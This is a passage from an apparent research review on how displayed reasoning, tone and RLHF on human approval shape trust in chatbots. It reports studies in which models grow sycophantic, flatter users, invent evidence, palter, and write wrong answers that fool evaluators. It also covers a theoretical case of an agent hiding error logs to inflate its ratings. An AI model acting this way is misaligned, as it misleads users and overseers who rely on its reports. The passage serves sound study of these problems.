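
Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether people prefer streaming text because it suggests effort or because it is easier to read. Participants would see the same answers, either unfolding at a readable pace or appearing mostly in a final burst, and half would learn that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If this information weakened the preference for unfolding text, people were probably judging effort. The researchers also suggest using answers of known accuracy and asking participants how likely a specific claim is to be correct before asking for their overall opinion. Unlike the votes, this would show whether streaming makes people believe errors.

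### Pauses in spoken conversation

People normally reply within a second in speech, so a pause that seems thoughtful in a text chat can seem like a failure in a spoken one. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk to nine characters in virtual reality, such as a hotel receptionist and a museum guide. The characters replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds.

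When nothing filled the silence, people rated the slowest characters as less competent than the fastest and felt more uncomfortable with them. At the end, 33 of the 54 participants chose a character that had taken 6.5 seconds to reply as their least favourite. In some conversations, the character touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see..." while the participant waited. This made the longer waits seem shorter but did not significantly improve ratings of competence.

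The competence question was whether the character was "reliable, competent, and interactive," so people could have given a low rating just because it was slow to interact. The study also did not test whether people believed what the characters told them.

### Displayed reasoning and trust

Many chatbots now show text about what the model is doing while users wait. A reasoning model generates a long series of intermediate tokens, its reasoning trace, before it answers. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of this trace instead of the trace itself.

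A display can raise trust even if it contains no reasoning. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people ask a chatbot for help with a habit they wanted to improve and with a difficult feeling. Two of the three groups saw a panel that showed the chatbot "thinking" for five seconds before it replied. The panel emphasised expertise for one group and emotional support for the other.

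The researchers had GPT-4o write this text separately and told it to describe the chatbot's values and intentions, not its reply. One participant who felt guilty about neglecting their parents saw a statement promising "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies." The chatbot then advised setting aside regular time for calls or visits. The instructions for generating the advice were the same in all three groups.

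On a 100-point scale of understanding and trust, the chatbot averaged 71.6 among people who saw the expertise text, 65.4 among those who saw the emotional text and 61.7 among those who saw no thinking text. The difference between the last two was not significant. Neither text significantly changed ratings of competence. One participant said the expertise text "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources," although the text gave no evidence for this claim.

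Two features of the experiment make the result harder to interpret. Only one of the scale's four questions asked about trust, while the others asked whether the chatbot understood the person's needs, goals and intentions. The panel also added a five-second wait that the third group did not have. To separate the effect of the text from that of the wait, researchers would need a group that waited five seconds and saw only a plain loading symbol.

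### Whether visible reasoning exposes errors

Readers who can follow a model's reasoning might be able to find the step where it goes wrong. Palod and colleagues tested this in their experiment with high school graduates and hard exam problems. Besides the explanations written after the fact, some participants saw DeepSeek R1's full reasoning trace, and others saw a summary of it.

| | Answer only | Full reasoning trace | Summary of the trace |
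|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% |
| All answers judged correctly | 53.8% | 60.4% | 56.2% |

The paper's abstract reports that reasoning traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but these figures do not support that. People who saw the full trace accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. Another table in the paper implies that acceptance of wrong answers did rise, but only from about 53% to 55%. People also judged the same share of answers correctly with the full trace as with the two-sided explanations that the researchers recommend. The groups were small, though, so the experiment does not establish that traces help either.

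Finding the reasoning helpful was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When participants said a reasoning trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgments were correct. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36% of answers, and 67% of their judgments were correct. These figures imply that about 45% of answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with 56% of those with unhelpful ones. A confusing trace may therefore be a weak sign that the answer is wrong, but a clear trace is little reason to trust it. Because participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

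*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read chains of reasoning containing deliberate errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. Those who agreed and trusted more also detected fewer errors. This could be because people check less carefully when they like a conclusion, or because they keep trusting a model when they miss its mistake.

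Omissions were the hardest errors to detect. Readers can check a false step against what they know, but they have to work out that a step is missing. Programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study faced a similar problem when a comment left out one of the conditions in the code.

### What displayed reasoning can leave out

A model's displayed reasoning can contain no false steps and still omit what led the model to its answer. If a user asks a maths question and mentions that she thinks the answer is 12, the model might settle on 12 because she suggested it, then write a plausible derivation that never mentions her suggestion. A reader who checked the derivation could find a mistake in the mathematics, but couldn't tell that the model would have given a different answer without her suggestion.

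Palod and colleagues cite evidence that a model's reasoning trace does not always reflect how it reached its answer, including the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They also cite recent experiments in which the correctness of a trace correlated only loosely with the correctness of the answer that followed, so a sound-looking trace can precede a wrong answer.

A summary of a reasoning trace may leave out the user's suggestion even if the full trace mentions it. Showing the whole trace would avoid that problem, but *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* points out that readers may still struggle to find an error in an accurate trace or to see how the error affects the final answer.

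## How training on human approval rewards style

The cues described so far can sway anyone who reads an answer, including the people whose judgments developers use to train the model. If these people favor confident or long answers, training can make the model write more of them. RLHF turns their judgments into a training signal in three stages, and style can affect each one.

### Comparisons, reward model and optimisation

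Developers start with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. For each prompt, they show a person two or more answers, and the person picks the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores is usually converted into the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. This uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which Arena also uses to rank models. Once trained, the reward model can score new answers without more human ratings.

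In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise:

average reward − (1/β) × KL

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. A larger β weakens the penalty on this divergence, so training can move the model further from its starting point to increase reward.

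Style can influence training at the first stage, when someone picks an answer for its tone. It can also do so at the second, because the reward model learns only which answer won. If people chose long answers for the information in them, the reward model may learn to reward length instead. The last stage can then amplify the effect, since a feature that wins slightly more than half the votes may end up in nearly every answer.

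Suppose a reward model has learned this formula, in which polish runs from 0 to 1:

reward = 1.0 × P(correct) + 0.4 × polish

Correctness has two and a half times the weight of polish. Between two equally accurate answers, the most polished possible would beat the plainest only 60% of the time. But suppose that, for the same effort, training can raise either the chance of being correct by 0.05 or polish by 1. The first adds 0.05 to the reward and the second adds 0.40, so training will add polish first, although voters care more about correctness. The assumption about effort is realistic where the model lacks the relevant knowledge, because it can still write a confident, well-organised answer on almost any subject.

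Once an answer is as polished as it can be, only correctness can raise its reward further. But real answers have many style features, and developers may stop training before the model has learned to maximize them all.

### Assertiveness, agreement and favoured words

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides errors from the people who judge answers. They gave models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers also checked a sample of about 60 answers for each instruction themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

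| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most, even though the instructions had told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers were not strictly unbiased judges. They also used the crowdworkers' most common verdict on each answer, so an error that only one crowdworker noticed did not count. This method would lower all the crowdworkers' error counts, but it doesn't explain why they fell as assertiveness rose.

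In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group rate the overall quality of answers and another mark ten types of error. Factual errors lowered the quality ratings much less than refusals did. Answers rated as more assertive also tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, though better answers may sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated as equally good. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, since the models differed in other ways.

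People also favour answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset published by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, then used a regression to predict which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. Each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points.

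Agreeing with a user who is right is helpful, so a general preference for agreement is little evidence that people also prefer it when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the last two rows is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

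| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In two of the three datasets, the preference for agreement was stronger when the user had a valid factual claim than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The worrying exception was Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own prompts, whereas Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the claim that people generally reward flattery, but they point out that a model trained mostly on valid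 claims could learn to agree with users even when they are wrong.

Training on human approval may even affect which words a model uses. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the same scientific abstracts. Per million words, the version trained on human preferences used "nuanced" 51 times and "underscore" 125 times, while the base version used them 0.6 and 4 times. The researchers also recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire annotators, to compare pairs of abstracts. They excluded nearly half of the participants for failing attention checks and similar reasons. The rest chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

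The reported p-value of under 0.01 overstates the evidence for this preference, because each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allowed for this, but it tested whether the share differed from zero rather than from 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a share of 52.4% could easily be chance. People also chose the wordier style only 46.6% of the time in pairs where it included "nuanced," the word whose use had grown most. Preference training may well have spread these words, but the experiment is weak evidence that raters liked them.

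### Length and hedges in reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF comes from longer answers. They trained small Llama models on three datasets: answers to web questions compared by human annotators, technical answers ranked by votes on Stack Exchange sites, and better and worse conversations that a model had generated on request.

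To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into groups spanning 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each group. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The win rates in the table come from language models imitating human judges, and 50% would mean no improvement on the starting model.

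| | Web questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

For web questions, nearly all the gain in reward came from longer answers. Only about 2% came from other changes, and this figure is rough because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, which kept answers shorter, that share rose to 15%.

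The length-only reward did as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons, but the judges seem to have cared about more than length. For web questions and conversations, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model barely helped, even though those answers were longer on average than the ones from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful.

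The reward models were the main source of the length bias. When the researchers rebalanced the web questions so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. It had apparently learned little except to favour long answers.

Careless annotation may make this worse. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the winner and loser in a growing share of comparisons, up to half, and the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39. With half the comparisons swapped, the labels were pure noise, so the preference for length could not have come from the annotators.

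Zhou and colleagues found that reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty, which may help explain why chatbots rarely express it. Annotators have an understandable reason to prefer answers without hedges, since people rarely rely on hedged ones, as in the trivia games. But penalising hedges when the model is unsure teaches it to sound certain without making it more accurate.

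Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions, then compared the model's scores for persuasive answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. The agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time when the correction was brief. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, although the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Much of the 95% may therefore reflect a preference for detail rather than agreement. The researchers used another reward model to pick the most convincing agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts, so ordinary sycophantic answers might have done worse.

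### When optimisation amplifies a preference

A biased reward model does not guarantee a more biased language model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when it leads to one. If training maximises the objective given earlier perfectly, the new model's probability of giving an answer y is:

starting probability of y × e^(β × reward of y) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. Training changes this share by:

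p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among correcting ones. Sycophancy on the prompt increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If β is small, this happens when agreeing answers have a higher average reward. If β is large, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make m₁ greater than m₀ even if the rest score badly.

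The proof applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks, so it also covers polish. In the earlier example, suppose half of the starting model's answers have full polish and the rest have none. Suppose also that half of the answers, independently of polish, are 5 percentage points more likely to be correct. With β = 5, training raises the share of polished answers from 50% to 88%, but raises the share of these more accurate answers only from 50% to 56%. Average accuracy rises by about 0.3 percentage points.

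The factor p × (1 − p) limits the damage. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. For the same reason, a model that never produces the right answer cannot learn it this way, however high the reward.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to people's choices. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the choices correctly, agreeing answers get the higher average reward when this quantity is positive:

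average of log(P / (1 − P))

P is the chance that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one, and the average covers all such pairs. Agreeing answers can win most pairs and the average can still be negative. Suppose one agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but beats a tenth, excellent correction only 1% of the time. The average log-odds is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, because the strong preference for the tenth correction outweighs the nine mild preferences for agreement. Weak optimisation would therefore reduce sycophancy.

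To see how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many factual questions. Public reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated more answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others. The average scores may differ for answers a model gives without being told whether to agree, but they correctly predicted the direction of change.

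Optimisation had similarly mixed effects on Anthropic's models. Sharma and colleagues found that picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to give in to a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. But during its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic when this stage began, so RLHF was not the only source.

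Replacing people with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." A small Llama model trained on rules that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% under rules that emphasised the opposite. The gap grew steadily from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000. The researchers had chosen 20 values likely to increase inappropriate agreement. When they chose values at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

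### Do annotators have stable preferences?

The reward model can only be as good as the choices it learns from, and some of those choices may not express a settled opinion. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real view on, or formed a view on the spot from whatever came to mind. In two datasets of annotator ratings, they found that inconsistency followed a pattern instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

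Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Style is likely to matter more when neither is clearly better. A person who can't tell which of two answers is more accurate still has to choose one, and may choose the one that reads better.

Wu tested whether annotators notice when someone swaps the answer they chose for the one they rejected. Fifty people picked the better of two AI answers and then explained why. On some trials, Wu presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate," although it called Lucifer a planet.

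The experiment shows that people's explanations are a poor guide to their choices. It is weaker evidence that the choices were arbitrary, because people made them before the swap, while they could see both answers. Someone may have a good reason for a choice and forget it a minute later, especially when the text is unfamiliar and the task is dull.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of approval training going wrong involved ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began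 restoring the previous version the next day, a process that took about 24 hours.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This and other changes, including ones to memory, had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

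OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It decided to trust the users' reactions, which measured approval and so couldn't show that the model had become too good at winning it.

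This case is more realistic than a laboratory experiment, but it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings. The incident also concerned agreement and flattery, so it provides no direct evidence about assertiveness, length or formatting.

### Real improvements and checkable rewards

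Training on approval teaches more than style, or it would not have become standard. In the data Sharma and colleagues analysed, people also rewarded truthful answers, and the reward model for Claude 2 usually scored a well-explained correction above a well-written falsehood. Crowdworkers in the same study tended to prefer the correction too, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, about half of the reward gain on technical questions remained after they accounted for length. Approval is therefore a more useful training signal when people can recognise a good answer than when they have to guess.

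For some tasks, developers can avoid the guessing by rewarding answers that pass a check, such as a unit test for code or a proof checker for mathematics. If the check is correctly designed and depends only on the result, a confident tone doesn't increase the reward. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes combining reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe with signals for whether users like them.

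How much this helps depends on the weights. In the two-feature example, correctness has a weight of 1, and a check would have to add 7 more for a 0.05 increase in the chance of being correct to gain as much as full polish. A smaller weight could be enough if practice on checkable problems made accuracy easier to improve. For instance, if the same effort raised the chance of being correct by 0.20, the total weight would only need to be 2.

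However, such checks work for fewer kinds of answers than human approval does. A unit test can show that a function returns the right values but not that its written explanation is true, and no program can reliably score advice about a difficult colleague. To judge such answers, developers still depend on people or on a model that imitates their judgment.

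## Whether approval training makes wrong answers more convincing

A model can win approval by being right or by seeming right, so training on approval could make its wrong answers harder to catch. Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry when it happens although no developer aimed at it. Their hypothesis involves three quantities:

- True correctness: whether the answer is right, by the best available standard
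- Human judgment: whether a person with limited time thinks it is right
- Training reward: the automatic score that training tries to raise

The training reward is an automatic substitute for human judgment, so it probably shares some of people's weaknesses. Sometimes a model exploits a flaw that only the reward has, for example by writing unreadable summaries that score well, and people notice at once. Unintended sophistry is harder to notice because the reward and human approval both rise while correctness does not.

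### The reading and programming experiments

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the reading task, which used the QuALITY dataset, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 531 answers with arguments, then trained it with PPO using one of two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions (the task-specific reward), and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena.

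In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests, an average of 34. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

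Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then judged the reading answers. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

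| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Evaluators who made more errors after RLHF | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. If it did not change at all, the first two rows imply that evaluators accepted about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong answers per 100, while the number of right answers they accepted changed by about −5, +1 and 0. Nearly all the extra approval after RLHF therefore went to wrong answers, unlike in the earlier example of an assistant with a new style, where polish made every answer more acceptable.

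The false positive rates come from roughly 100 questions per experiment, because the researchers compared only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increase in each evaluator's errors was statistically significant in both reading experiments (p = 0.003) but only barely in the programming experiment (p = 0.049), which had ten evaluators. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort does not explain the errors.

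### How the wrong answers persuaded people

The reading model invented evidence before and after RLHF, but the invented evidence was more believable afterward. When asked about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the original model gave a vague argument for the wrong answer. The trained model gave the same answer with made-up statistics about the benefit to national economies, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The original model also sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their causal errors were subtler.

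After RLHF, wrong programs were harder to read because they had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators therefore had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the dataset's tests. The original model's program passed 58% of the dataset's tests, but the evaluator rejected it because its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

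To check whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. On the reading task, these models' explanations were often so unconvincing that evaluators chose "unsure."

However, a model's work can become harder to check even without any reward for persuading people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), researchers trained a model only to reach correct answers, and people with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging its work.

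Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs by reading the model's internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF, although a similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Methods that catch deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that become convincing by accident.

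### The challenge to the reading result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training setup may explain much of this result. They at first reproduced one of the experiments, with the Arena reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But each model they trained gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The pre-RLHF reading model that Wen and colleagues released also chose B for 88.5% of questions.

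The code suggested why. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument from the model being trained, but not the story, so it could not tell real quotations from invented ones. The model being trained received only the first 482 tokens of the story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these openings contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged 88.6% of them insufficient in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set. The model being trained therefore usually had to guess, and it could then raise its reward only by arguing better for its guess.

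Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper does not mention these features. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the inputs for the model in training, which received at least the beginning. Readers therefore could not have worked out the setup from the table.

They then gave both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which could handle longer texts. They also had it reason before choosing an answer, and gave the reward model clearer instructions. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen slightly, from about 52% to 50%.

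In another run, Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept the newer model and prompts, and accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the story therefore seems to account for most of the improvement. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline depended on either the older model or its prompts, but they did not test which.

They count a run as exploiting the reward only if the reward rises and accuracy falls. But unintended sophistry can occur without a drop in accuracy, because a model that keeps guessing but argues more convincingly would also mislead people. Only a test with human evaluators could show whether that happened in the run with cut stories.

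Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They also did not rerun the reading experiment with the task-specific reward, although that reward model had the same fault and had also been trained without the stories. They found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

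### The reply, and what each side establishes

Wen and colleagues replied that the experiment was meant to study flawed supervision. They had not told the model to deceive, shown it examples of deception or rewarded deception directly. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They argued that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They accepted that the line between intended and unintended deception is open to debate.

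The point about time is reasonable. A passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The evaluators had three minutes. But someone with three minutes can search the passage for a suspicious quotation. The reward model could not do that, so it was a worse judge than the people it was meant to imitate. The time limit also does not explain why the model in training should see too little of the story to answer.

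The human results are still evidence about these particular models. When a model has no access to the correct answer and its reward is not based on it, training can produce arguments that mislead even people who have the text. This could happen in practice wherever annotators judge answers they cannot check. But the experiments do not show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, or how large the effect is when the model can find the right answer.

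Chandna and colleagues show that approval training can improve accuracy, but they do not rule out that the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as in their run, while the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study. Out of every 100 answers, people would then accept about 20 wrong ones instead of 24. They would be better off overall, even though each wrong answer would be much harder to catch.

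The criticism affects the programming result least, but that result is also the least like ordinary RLHF, because the reward came from two tests rather than human judgments. All the models were small. A larger model might find the right answer more often, but it might also argue more convincingly for its wrong answers.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is a mathematical study of what happens when evaluators do not see everything a model did. For example, someone rating a chatbot's answer may not have seen the web pages it read. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and bases the rating on that belief. Standard RLHF treats this rating as if it came from someone who saw everything.

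Let V be the true average value of a model's behaviour and S its average value as it seems to the evaluator. In some cases the evaluator overestimates the value and in others she underestimates it. If O is the average overestimate and U the average underestimate, counting zero where there is none, then:

S − V = O − U

If no behaviour is both truly best and best in the evaluator's view, the behaviour that seems best has a higher S and a lower V than the one that is truly best. Its S − V is therefore larger, so it must have a larger O, a smaller U, or both. Lang and colleagues call the harmful forms of these changes deceptive inflation, in which the model looks better by causing overestimates, and overjustification, in which it gives up real value to avoid being underrated.

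In one example, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the evaluator sees. Suppose the installation works half the time, and that success is worth 10, a reported failure −5, a hidden failure −8 and not trying 0. An agent that reports errors is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 on average, while one that hides them is worth only 1. But when the log shows nothing, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is p, hiding errors seems to her to be worth 5 − 4p on average. This is more than 2.5 whenever p is below 0.625, and RLHF would then teach the agent to hide errors.

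Too much suspicion from the evaluator causes overjustification. If she assumes that a silent log means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print long logs that she would rather not read. A chatbot that pads its answers to prove it has done the work would be a similar case.

When answers are either right or wrong and the evaluator is sure of every verdict, O is the share of all answers that are false positives and U is the share that are false negatives. If approval rises while accuracy stays the same, false positives must increase or false negatives must decrease. The theory does not predict which will happen, but in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the change was almost entirely an increase in false positives.

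The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, perfect optimisation and an evaluator whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. It also compares the trained model with the best possible one, not with the same model before training, so RLHF could make a model more honest and still leave some deceptive inflation. The theorem shows that hidden information can create an incentive to mislead, but not how much that incentive affects a real chatbot.

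### Later experiments on training and persuasion

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a shopping experiment on people who could not see the relevant facts until after they had decided. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3 8B to advise customers on products whose features only the chatbot could see. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had found out more about the product. A larger language model played the customer and gave all these ratings.

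The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, before and after learning whether the product they had bought met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
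| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Until they learned the outcome, people were equally satisfied with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and the one trained on ratings given after the outcome. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed. This is close to what Lang and colleagues predict. The human experiment shows that immediate approval was a worse training signal than approval after the outcome. But it did not include the model from before training, so it can't show whether training on immediate ratings made the chatbot mislead people more. The researchers' simulations did include the original model, and in them training on immediate ratings made customers worse off as their satisfaction rose.

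*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a shopping test, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression.

Preference training does not always make a model more persuasive, even when persuasion is the goal. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people in the United States read texts on ten political issues. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on persuasive arguments increased how far its texts moved people's opinions (d = 0.30). Further preference training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added almost nothing (d = 0.03). Those pairs came from the same dataset as the first arguments, so the model may have had little left to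 learn from them. The experiment also measured changes of opinion, which are weak evidence of whether people would catch a factual error.

### Persuasive models that argue opposite sides

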